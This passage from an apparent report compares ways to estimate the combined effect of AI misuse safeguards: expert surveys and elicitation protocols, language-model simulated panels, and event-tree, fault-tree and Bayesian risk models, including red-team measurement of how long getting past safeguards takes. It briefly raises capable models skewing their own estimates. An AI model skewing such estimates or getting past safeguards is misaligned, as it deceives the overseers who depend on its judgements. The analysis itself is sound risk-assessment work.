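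We cannot tell how much of these reductions to attribute to each measure, because the experts had no list of measures to consider. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a share of GDP to spend on mitigation, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages.

This makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose two experts agree that a risk is 20 per cent, that disclosure rules would lower it to 16 per cent, and that disclosure rules plus licensing would lower it to 8 per cent. If one of them counts only disclosure rules as pragmatic and the other includes licensing, their answers average 12 per cent. Neither expert believes that either package would lower the risk to 12 per cent, even though the average looks like an estimate for a single package.

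The reductions are also surprisingly similar across risks. The average severity score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk, even though the risks range from loss of privacy to environmental harm and weapons. Perhaps pragmatic efforts would help about equally with all of them, but it seems at least as likely that many experts lowered each estimate somewhat because the scenario described people trying to reduce the risks.

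The absolute levels are also doubtful. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a study. If the experts overestimated both scenarios by the same factor, the shares in the last column would still be right, but the reductions in percentage points would be too large. Adding the 24 probabilities does not give the total chance of a catastrophe either, because one catastrophe could make others more likely and the experts did not estimate how often they would occur together.

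### Growing doubts about feasibility

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a smaller Delphi study for the research organisation RAND. Twenty-four US-based experts in AI technology and policy took part in three rounds in January and February 2025. They assessed how well each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could give developers a reason to make catastrophes less likely.

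The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were either desirable or feasible. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards. They saw the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

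By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned from one another about obstacles they had overlooked, which is the purpose of the Delphi method. They may also have conformed to the group's opinion, or reacted to events, since a new US administration took office during those two months. With only 24 participants, each about 4 per cent of the panel, a few changes of mind could shift a result noticeably.

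The main findings concern one category at a time, but one suggestion involves a combination. Romanosky and colleagues propose well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued or prosecuted for testing a model in good faith. An incentive to report faults achieves little if researchers are too afraid of legal action to look for them, so safe harbours might add more alongside such an incentive than they would alone.

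### Why the panels disagree about audits

Audits were the most popular choice in Uuk and colleagues' survey but among the least promising categories in RAND's. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the panels answered different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would reduce risk if the law required them and everyone did their job well, while RAND's panel judged whether mandatory audits were desirable and feasible.

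One person could consistently give both answers. Suppose an expert thinks mandatory audits would lower a risk from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, but have only a 10 per cent chance of becoming law. A voluntary standard would lower the risk only to 9 per cent, but has a 60 per cent chance of being adopted. The expert would say that audits would work better once in force. But the expected reduction is 0.4 percentage points for audits and 0.6 for the voluntary standard, so the standard is more promising to pursue.

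Uuk and colleagues also used "feasible" more narrowly in the earlier survey. They told experts to mark a measure as not feasible if the science or technology was too immature, and 98 per cent considered audits feasible in that sense. Those experts could still doubt that Congress would pass a law requiring audits.

Different assumptions may not explain the whole disagreement. RAND's experts also doubted whether strict measures were desirable, possibly because of their costs. The earlier survey largely left costs aside, and Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who thought a measure would work did not necessarily want it adopted. The panels also differed. About 80 per cent of the earlier panel worked in universities or non-profits, and only 41 per cent lived in the United States.

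The panels agreed more about disclosure. RAND's experts favoured incentives to find and disclose risks, and the earlier panel put incident reporting near the top of both rankings. The match is only partial, because only 32 per cent of the earlier panel's sets included bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults.

Doubts about adoption matter more for a set of measures than for a single one. If four mandatory measures each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming law, the chance of getting at least one would be about 34 per cent. If all four were in one bill with a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance of getting any would be only 10 per cent, because the bill's defeat would block them all.

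## Designing an expert elicitation that captures interaction

A company or regulator can ask experts how much risk would remain under a specified set of measures and how often two measures would fail on the same cases, two questions that these surveys left out. Specialists in fields with little data, such as nuclear safety and conservation, have developed methods for asking experts about single quantities. There is less research on asking how quantities depend on each other, but it is still useful.

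### Writing the questions

Suppose the company with the coding agent has four measures against criminals: identity checks, refusal training, a filter and account monitoring. Its questionnaire could open with this scenario:

"In this scenario, criminal groups make 100 serious attempts in the year after release to get the agent's help in breaking into a company's network. Staff read every alert within a day, and the criminals know which measures exist. Without any of the four measures, all 100 attempts would get the agent's help."

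The last sentence gives the baseline. Without it, one expert might assume that half the criminals would find the agent useless anyway, and the experts' answers would differ for a reason unrelated to the measures.

The experts then estimate how many of the 100 attempts would succeed under a few named packages, such as the company's present measures, the same measures plus monitoring, and all four. Next, they answer conditional questions such as "Of the attempts that the filter would miss, how many would monitoring also miss?" An audit fits this format if the question is about faults in the model instead of attempts, for example, "If the audit misses a fault, how likely is the filter to miss the requests that exploit it?"

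In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend asking for counts, such as "how many of 100", because people misunderstand them less often than percentages. They also warn that experts' estimates tend to stay close to any figure they see beforehand, even an irrelevant one, and advise holding back background data until everyone has answered once. Experts have to see the baseline before they answer, however, so it needs checking first. Murray and colleagues tried out one such check, secretly falsifying three of the twelve baseline probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three.

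### Four question formats compared

The formats differ in what they can establish and in how much work they demand.

| Format | What the answers identify | Questions for 4 measures | Questions for 10 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scale | How many experts think each measure works | 4 | 10 |
| Direct probabilities | Each measure's failure rate, and the risk left by one named package | 5 | 11 |
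| Conditional probabilities for pairs, plus single failure rates | How often each pair fails together, and a range for the whole set | 10 | 55 |
| Randomised packages | Each measure's average effect and each pair's interaction | At least 11 packages | At least 56 packages |

Agreement scales, as used in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, are the easiest to answer, but they leave the size of the effect vague. Respondents may also rate how much they like a measure instead of how much it would achieve.

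Asking for probabilities directly avoids this vagueness. A question about a named package of mitigations is the only format that yields their combined effect in one step, but the answer doesn't show how the expert allowed for overlap. Experts also tend to be overconfident and to overlook information. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers, one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

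Conditional questions about pairs of mitigations address overlap directly, but they invite two errors. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a research review, lists both. "Illusory correlation" means seeing a connection that does not exist, often because a few striking coincidences come easily to mind. "Confusion of the inverse" means mistaking the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. For example, refusal training might miss 80 per cent of what the filter misses, while the filter misses only 40 per cent of what refusal training misses. A hurried expert could easily give one figure when asked for the other.

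*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes two experiments that compared six other ways to ask about dependence, including a general rating of how strongly two quantities are related, a correlation coefficient, and the probability that both events happen. Werner and colleagues find that questions about unobservable quantities, such as correlations, do well on both accuracy and consistency, although they describe the evidence on question wording as often conflicting. For safeguards, conditional counts have the advantage that a later test can check them.

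The idea of randomising packages comes from factorial surveys, in which each respondent judges a random selection of cases. Four measures give 16 possible packages, and each expert might estimate the risk left by eight of them, chosen at random. Comparing the average estimates for packages with and without monitoring then shows how much the experts think it contributes. In a conjoint survey, respondents usually choose between two packages instead. This is easier, but the choices show only which package they think is safer, not whether it leaves a risk of 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

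Experts facing a long series of packages may fall back on a shortcut, such as subtracting ten attempts for each measure listed. The analysis would then find no interaction on the additive scale, even though the experts had not considered whether the measures interact. The format also needs many answers. With 27 measures, even 300 answers would be too few to estimate every pairwise interaction.

For a small set of measures, it is probably best to ask conditional questions about pairs and a direct question about the full package. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Asking about each measure and each pair takes 15 questions for five measures and 21 for six. A company with more than five measures has to group them, spread the work over several weeks or divide the questions between panels.

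### The IDEA protocol, step by step

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a form of the Delphi method that grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. Murray and colleagues used it for their cyber models. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, since age, reputation and publications are poor predictors of who will judge well. Beyond 6 to 12 participants, accuracy improves only slightly.

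1. *Investigate.* The organisers explain the questions at an opening meeting. Each expert then answers privately, giving the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The limits come first so that experts consider extreme possibilities before they settle on a best guess.
2. *Compare.* An analyst corrects obvious slips, converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence, and shows everyone the results under code names.
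3. *Discuss.* A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure higher or lower. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether people have read the question differently. They do not have to agree.
4. *Estimate.* The experts answer again, privately.
5. *Aggregate.* The analyst combines the second-round answers, usually by averaging the lowest, best and highest figures separately.

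In step 2, suppose an expert's best guess is 12 attempts, with limits of 6 and 24 and 60 per cent confidence. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60 to get an 80 per cent range, which runs from 4 to 28. Experts who think the new range misrepresents their view can change it in the second round. Hemming and colleagues report that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when the questioner sets it.

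The discussion can change the estimate a great deal. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their figures and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. More broadly, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled answers almost always beat individual ones and that the discussion round improved both.

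Discussion is likely to be even more useful for questions about combinations, because experts can disagree about the mechanism as well as the number. One expert may know that the monitoring team looks only at accounts the filter has flagged. Once the others hear this, they should raise their estimates of how often the filter and the monitoring fail together.

### A worked example with four measures

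Suppose one expert estimates that, facing all 100 attempts alone, the identity checks would miss 50, refusal training 40, monitoring 30 and the filter 20. The expert then answers six conditional questions:

| Of the attempts missed by… | …how many would this measure also miss? | Attempts that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| The filter (20) | Refusal training: 80% | 16 |
| The filter (20) | Monitoring: 60% | 12 |
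| The filter (20) | Identity checks: 70% | 14 |
| Refusal training (40) | Monitoring: 10% | 4 |
| Refusal training (40) | Identity checks: 50% | 20 |
| Monitoring (30) | Identity checks: 60% | 18 |

Before using these answers, the analyst checks that they are consistent with each other. A pair of mitigations cannot miss more attempts than its better member misses alone, and every row meets this condition. An expert who had answered the first question backwards, and said that the filter misses 80 per cent of the 40 attempts that get past refusal training, would have failed the check, because that would be 32 attempts and the filter misses only 20 in total.

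A conflict appears when the analyst compares three rows. Of the 20 attempts that get past the filter, 16 also get past refusal training and 12 get past monitoring. Since 16 and 12 add up to 28, which is 8 more than 20, at least 8 of the 20 must get past both. But according to the fourth row, only 4 of all 100 attempts get past both.

The analyst should return the conflict to the expert instead of quietly adjusting a number, because any of the three answers could be wrong. Suppose the expert had been thinking of amateurs when answering the fourth question, and now changes that answer from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, or 16 attempts. All ten answers are then compatible.

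They still do not determine exactly how many attempts get past all four measures, but they show that the number is between 2 and 12. Only 12 attempts get past both the filter and monitoring, so no more than 12 can get past all four. Of the 20 that get past the filter, refusal training stops 4, monitoring stops 8 and the identity checks stop 6. Together these three stop at most 18, which happens if no two of them stop the same attempt, so at least 2 get through.

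The answers therefore imply that between 2 and 12 attempts in 100 would succeed. The individual failure rates alone would have allowed anything from 0 to 20. Multiplying those rates gives 1.2, which is below 2, so this expert cannot consistently believe that the four measures fail independently. If the same expert had earlier estimated that 1 attempt would succeed against the full package, they would need to reconsider that answer too.

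With more measures, a computer can do this by linear programming. It divides the attempts among the possible combinations of success and failure, 16 in this case, and finds the divisions that match every answer and give the lowest and highest totals. If no division matches, the answers contradict each other. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies the same idea to risk models whose inputs are uncertain. The expert's ten answers are uncertain too, but the range from 2 to 12 treats them as exact. Using the lowest and highest plausible figures for each answer would widen the range.

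Two more questions would narrow the range to a single figure. The expert first estimates how many of the 12 attempts that get past the filter and monitoring would also get past refusal training. If the answer is 10, the expert then estimates how many of those 10 would also get past the identity checks. If that answer is 7, the residual risk is 7 per cent. This chain of questions needs only one question per measure, but it gives no figure for most smaller packages, and the expert has to keep one more condition in mind with each question.

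*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) sets out a similar sequence for continuous quantities. It also offers an optional shortcut, in which the analyst assumes no further dependence beyond a chosen point and stops asking about it. In the example, the analyst could ask only about the attempts the filter misses and multiply the answers, giving 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 6.7 attempts. For 27 measures, that would take 26 conditional questions instead of 351. But the shortcut assumes that the other measures fail independently on attempts that get past the filter, which is doubtful if some attempts are hard for every measure to detect.

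### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the best-known alternative to weighting every expert's answers equally. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each question, they give three figures that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below.

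With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have 1 true value fall below their lowest figure, 9 in each of the two middle intervals, and 1 above their highest figure. Suppose expert A's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and expert B's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least this far from the expected ones. It is about 0.62 for A and 0.0001 for B, whose ranges were much too narrow.

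Cooke's method multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight by always answering "somewhere between 0 and 100". Even if B's information score were three times A's, B would have almost no influence on the result. Analysts often exclude experts below a minimum calibration score.

For technical safeguards, a developer could base test questions on unpublished results, such as how often a filter and a monitor missed the same attacks in an earlier red-team exercise. Few comparable results exist for audits or whistleblower laws. Experts who judge single failure rates well may not judge dependence well, so some test questions should concern pairs of mitigations. Researchers have proposed ways to score answers about dependence, but Werner and colleagues conclude that only some properties of the usual scoring rules still apply.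 *SEJ applications* (2022), Cooke's list of studies that use structured expert judgement, has 31 entries for natural hazards and only one for information security, so the method has little track record on similar problems.

### Averaging or reporting disagreement

Averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreement that a decision-maker needs to know about. Suppose one expert thinks that 1 to 3 attempts in 100 would succeed and another thinks 21 to 31. Averaging their limits gives a range of 11 to 17, which neither considers plausible. A mixture, which gives half the probability to each expert's view, keeps both possibilities. Hemming and colleagues prefer averaging the limits because it is quick and participants understand it, but they acknowledge research on 73 expert studies in which averaging the experts' whole distributions worked better.

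The result also depends on whether the analyst combines each expert's answers before or after averaging across experts. Suppose one expert thinks the filter misses 10 attempts in 100 and monitoring misses 20 per cent of those, so 2 get through. Another thinks the filter misses 50 and monitoring misses 80 per cent of those, so 40 get through. The average of their results is 21. If the analyst averages the answers to each question first, the result is 30 × 0.5 = 15, because this ignores that the same expert gave both of the higher estimates. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing all the figures for each run of their model from a single expert.

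Whatever the method, Hemming and colleagues advise publishing each expert's final estimate next to the combined one. If the experts fall into two camps and the acceptable limit lies between their estimates, the company should report each camp's estimate separately and say what the camps disagree about. An average would hide this disagreement, which a test can sometimes settle.

### Language models as simulated experts

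Expert panels are slow and hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 estimates for a single risk model. Researchers have therefore tried giving the questions to language models playing experts, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels of five such personas on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

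The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study also agreed with each other more than the human ones did. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Some estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which none of the evidence they were given could justify.

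Using more personas does little to fix this. In one comparison by Lorenz and Fritz, different personas on the same model gave first-round answers 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Personas that run on one model share a cause of error, as do filters built from one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A simulated panel should include several unrelated models, and the first-round spread is a better guide to uncertainty than the final one.

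Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure. A model that fails to recognise a disguised request as dangerous may also underestimate how often a filter built from it will miss such requests. More capable models might infer what their estimates are for and skew them. Policymakers may trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the two are equally accurate.

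None of these studies asked simulated experts how often safeguards fail together, so the simulated experts' good results on single quantities do not show that they can judge combinations. But they can already help to find faults in a questionnaire. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were far too low because four of the five panellists on each model had multiplied the amount victims pay by the share who pay. The instructions gave both figures, and the panellists' written reasoning revealed the mistake. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. A company could test its conditional questions on such a panel in the same way before asking its experts for a month of their time.

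## Building a risk model that contains the measures

Expert estimates and test results usually cover one measure, one pair of measures or one package at a time. A risk model connects them to harm. It sets out the steps by which misuse leads to damage, gives each step a probability and includes the measures in the calculation, so a company can remove or improve a measure and see how the total risk changes.

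Suppose criminals want the coding agent's help to break into companies' networks, lock the files and demand a ransom. The developer's identity checks on customers reduce the number of attempts, and its account monitoring and filters on requests and answers lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. A government programme reduces the damage by helping companies keep backups, so that victims can restore their files without paying.

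### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever the outcome could differ. Here it starts with a criminal asking the agent for help. Suppose the filter misses 20 per cent of attempts, and monitoring misses 60 per cent of those. Criminals who get the agent's help break into the network 25 per cent of the time. Half of the victims have working backups and lose $1 million each, and the rest lose $4 million each.

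| What happens | Probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the attempt | 80% | None |
| The filter misses it, but monitoring stops it | 8% | None |
| Both miss it, but the target's own defences hold | 9% | None |
| The attack succeeds and the victim has backups | 1.5% | $1 million |
| The attack succeeds and the victim has no backups | 1.5% | $4 million |

The average loss is $75,000 per attempt. If the identity checks have cut the number of attempts from 200 a year to 100, the expected loss is $7.5 million a year. With none of the measures, 50 of the 200 attempts would succeed and cost $4 million each, or $200 million a year.

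Because these factors multiply, the saving from each measure depends on the others. Backups alone would save $75 million a year, but adding them to the other three measures saves only $4.5 million a year.

The tree accounts for the overlap between the filter and monitoring if each probability is conditional on what happened earlier on the same path. Monitoring misses 30 per cent of all attempts, and using that figure instead of the miss rate for attempts that get past the filter would halve the estimated loss. Similarly, if the identity checks mainly turn away amateurs, the remaining 100 attempts come from more skilled criminals, and the failure rates in the tree are probably too low.

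A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Suppose the unwanted event is that an attempt gets past both the filter and the monitoring. An "AND gate" shows that both must fail. Under each measure, an "OR gate" lists causes that are each enough to make it fail:

- The filter fails if the request is in a rare language (11 per cent of attempts) or the method of attack is too new to recognise (10 per cent).
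- Monitoring fails if the criminal spreads the requests over many accounts (22 per cent) or the method is too new to recognise (the same 10 per cent).

If the three causes are independent, the filter fails in about 20 per cent of attempts and monitoring in about 30 per cent. A new method defeats both measures at once, so the probability that both fail is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.22, or about 12 per cent, which matches the event tree. Multiplying the two failure rates at the AND gate would give only 6 per cent, because it treats the two failures as independent.

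Engineers call the smallest combinations of causes that produce the unwanted event "minimal cut sets". This tree has two. One is a new method by itself, and the other is a rare language together with many accounts. If a cut set has only one cause, that cause alone can defeat every layer. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees was a study of nuclear reactor accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

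### A network with a common cause

Trees become awkward when one condition affects many steps. A Bayesian network handles this more easily. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables pointing to it.

Suppose a developer evaluates a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, with a 20 per cent chance of missing one. Three measures rely on the findings. The developer trains the model to refuse the requests that the evaluation identified as dangerous, tunes the filter to block them, and tells the monitoring staff to look for them. Each measure fails 80 per cent of the time if the evaluation misses the capability, and 10 per cent of the time if it finds it. Given the evaluation's result, the three failures are independent.

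The network has an arrow from the evaluation to each measure. Each measure fails 24 per cent of the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.24³, or 1.4 per cent, of cases. The network instead gives:

0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.1024 + 0.0008 = 0.1032

The joint failure rate is therefore 10.3 per cent, more than seven times the estimate from multiplying. The developer can use the same calculation to compare improvements.

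| Set of measures | Multiplying overall failure rates | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The three measures | 1.4% | 10.3% |
| With a fourth measure of the same kind | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| With a fourth measure that does not rely on the evaluation | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| The three measures, with the evaluation missing half as often | 0.5% | 5.2% |

Adding a fourth measure of the same kind helps little, because it usually fails when the others do. Halving the probability of the common cause helps as much as doubling the number of measures to six. But the best option in the table is adding a measure that fails 24 per cent of the time whether or not the evaluation has worked.

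The 10.3 per cent is also an average of two situations. If the evaluation found the capability, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three measures. If it didn't, about half of all attempts do. The developer therefore has a one-in-five chance of a disastrous year, which calls for different preparations from a steady failure rate of 10 per cent. Safeguard tests may not reveal this, because the developer will design them around the capabilities it knows about, and such tests would show a joint failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

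An analyst can also reason from effects to causes. If the filter misses an attack, the probability that the evaluation missed the capability rises from 20 to 67 per cent, since 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67. The probability that monitoring will also miss the attack rises from 24 to 57 per cent. The developer should therefore recheck the evaluation as well as the filter after even one confirmed miss.

### SaferAI's six steps

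The research organisation SaferAI has developed the most detailed method so far for building such models for AI. Murray and colleagues set it out in December 2025:

1. Choose a manageable number of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
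3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could complete harder and harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that gives a range for the yearly harm.

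Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around in it. Their indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software faults for which companies had offered rewards.

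The steps form a Bayesian network with small fault trees inside it. An attacker must succeed at every step joined by an AND gate, but at only one of those joined by an OR gate. The researchers added a "CHOICE" gate for attackers who must commit to one route. If two independent routes each work 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 51 per cent of the time, while one who has to choose succeeds only 30 per cent. A measure that forces attackers to choose, such as suspending an account after the first failure, can therefore reduce risk without making either route harder.

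The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces fixed figures with ranges. Suppose the filter might miss anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent of attempts, and monitoring might miss anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent of what the filter misses, with every value in each range equally likely. In each run, a computer draws one value from each range and multiplies them. Across thousands of runs, an average of 12 attempts in 100 get past both measures, but in about 10 per cent of runs more than 18 in 100 get past.

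The filter and monitoring might both do worse than expected for the same reason, such as a rise in criminals' skill. If the two rates are always high or low together, about 23 per cent of runs exceed 18, even though the range for each rate is unchanged. Drawing the two rates separately would then underestimate the chance of a very bad result.

Murray and colleagues handle dependence in three main ways. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the previous step has succeeded. All the steps also depend on the benchmark scores, which act as a common cause, so a more capable AI can make many steps easier at once. Each simulation run uses a single expert's estimates, which keeps that expert's optimism or pessimism consistent across the steps.

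The models also omit other dependencies. A higher success rate would probably attract more attackers, but the models do not link the two. They also treat each step as a complete success or a complete failure, although in practice a clumsy break-in might make a later step harder. The researchers considered copulas, mathematical functions that link variables without specifying a cause, but left them out to keep the models simple.

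In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher expected losses with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, partly because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario and language models estimated it in the rest.

The risk models have a more basic gap for judging mitigations, because Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They left safeguards out because even leading AI models could still be tricked into ignoring them. They also left out new defences that potential victims might adopt, since they expected attackers to take up AI faster. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

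A single multiplier would be a useful start, but it reduces the measures' combined effect to one number, which someone would still have to work out. It also leaves out which attackers get through and how they share what they learn. If one criminal publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards, all the others gain access at the same time. A shared variable for "a working trick is in circulation" would represent this better than a separate probability for each attacker.

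### Putting defensive controls in the network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks that include defences as variables to estimate the probability that AI has pushed a cyber risk past an intolerable level. Its example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal information or break into a network. The variables include how well the AI writes and how well technical filters work, and the outcome is whether an employee opens the malicious email.

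They published the structure of this network without a full set of probabilities, but invented figures can show what it would offer. Suppose half of all phishing emails are polished and half are clumsy. The email filter misses 30 per cent of the polished ones and 5 per cent of the clumsy ones. Employees would open 50 per cent of the polished ones and 10 per cent of the clumsy ones. The share of emails that an employee opens is then:

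0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0775, or about 7.8 per cent

Multiplying the overall failure rates of the filter and the employees gives only 5.3 per cent. The quality of the writing is a common cause of both failures, since good writing helps an email get past both the filter and the employees.

Suppose better AI raises the share of polished emails to 90 per cent. Employees would open 13.6 per cent of all emails sent. If the company improved the filter so that it missed only 15 per cent of polished emails, the figure would fall to 6.8 per cent. If it instead trained its staff so that they opened 40 per cent of the polished emails that reached them, rather than 50, the figure would be 10.9 per cent. The company can compare these defences before paying for either, and can test them under different assumptions about how AI will develop.

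Jackson and colleagues list evidence that could supply such figures, including red-team tests of filters, the time defenders take to contain an attack, how often AI models refuse dangerous requests, and whether organisations can afford a defence and are likely to apply it properly. The last item matters because even a filter that works well in tests protects only those who install it. But they found no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and they expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer fairly narrow questions.

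The size of the probability tables is a serious limit. If a variable depends on ten others that are each either present or absent, its table needs 1,024 probabilities. The kind of OR gate that Murray and colleagues describe needs only ten, one for each cause, and combines them in the same way as independent false alarms. But this reduction is possible only if we assume that the causes act independently. A network with many of these gates may therefore appear to account for interactions between measures even though its builders have assumed that most of them don't exist.

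### Turning effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model. It estimates how much time a person would have to spend to defeat all the safeguards together, and how many people would give up before then. This does not require a failure rate for each safeguard.

The model concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who need at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. A red team tries to get the AI to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. The developer's calculation is then:

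risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long novices are willing to keep trying. Experts estimate this, along with the chance of success after a given time with an unprotected AI and with no AI at all. To include the safeguards, the developer adds the time needed to defeat them:

chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E) = chance without safeguards after r/Q

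Here r is the number of requests the novice has had answered, Q is the number an unprotected AI would answer per day, and E is the number of extra days the novice spends getting around the safeguards. Suppose the novice needs 300 answers and an unprotected AI would give 10 a day, so the work would take 30 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 90 days.

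The next table assumes that the safeguards always triple the time needed in this way. Its other figures are also invented.

| Time the novice will invest | Share of novices | Chance with no AI | With unprotected AI | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 90 days | 30% | 2% | 12% | 5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Average | | 1.4% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

With 10 attempts a year and damage of $50 million per successful attempt, the expected harm is $7 million a year with no AI, $40.5 million with the unprotected AI and $15.5 million with the protected AI. Together, the safeguards therefore reduce expected harm by $25 million a year, although the protected AI still adds $8.5 million a year to the harm expected without any AI.

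The main advantage of this approach is that the red team faces most of the safeguards together. If one trick defeats both refusal training and the filter, the recorded time will be short, and modelers don't have to estimate how correlated the two safeguards' failures are.

Clymer and colleagues propose testing account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the red team and make its results erratic. In the main test, the developer tells red team members when it would have banned them, but lets them continue. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer then adds this time to the main result for each ban. If a member spends 40 hours getting answers and would have been banned five times, and each new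 account takes 8 hours, the total is 80 hours.

This sum assumes that the costs add up and that a banned person will come back. It could be too high if criminals can buy accounts in bulk, since five might cost little more than one. It could be too low if each ban makes the developer more suspicious of the next application. It also leaves out people who give up after a ban because they fear the police, unless the analyst converts that fear into hours. A small trial with real bans could show whether the sum is roughly right.

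Even if the extra times from different safeguards add up, the reductions in risk do not. Suppose bans account for half of the extra time in the table, so that the other safeguards alone double the time needed. Suppose novices with an unprotected AI would have a 2 per cent chance of success after 15 days and an 8 per cent chance after 45. With every safeguard except bans, the average chance of success would then be 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 per cent. The other safeguards therefore lower the chance by 3.3 percentage points, from 8.1 to 4.8, while bans lower it by only another 1.7 points, although both add the same amount of time.

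Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose figures that err on the side of caution. One is that attempts are independent, which fails if somebody publishes a "universal jailbreak", a simple trick that gets the AI to answer any question. In their separate simulation of this case, which uses example figures, the risk passes the acceptable limit three months after the trick appears, so a developer who can respond within one month has enough time. A one-month response would be too slow for harms that take only days to carry out.

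The model can also include measures outside the company. Stronger computer networks would lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and better emergency services would lower the damage. But someone has to estimate these effects separately. Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and warn that overcautious figures could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

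### Comparing several simple models

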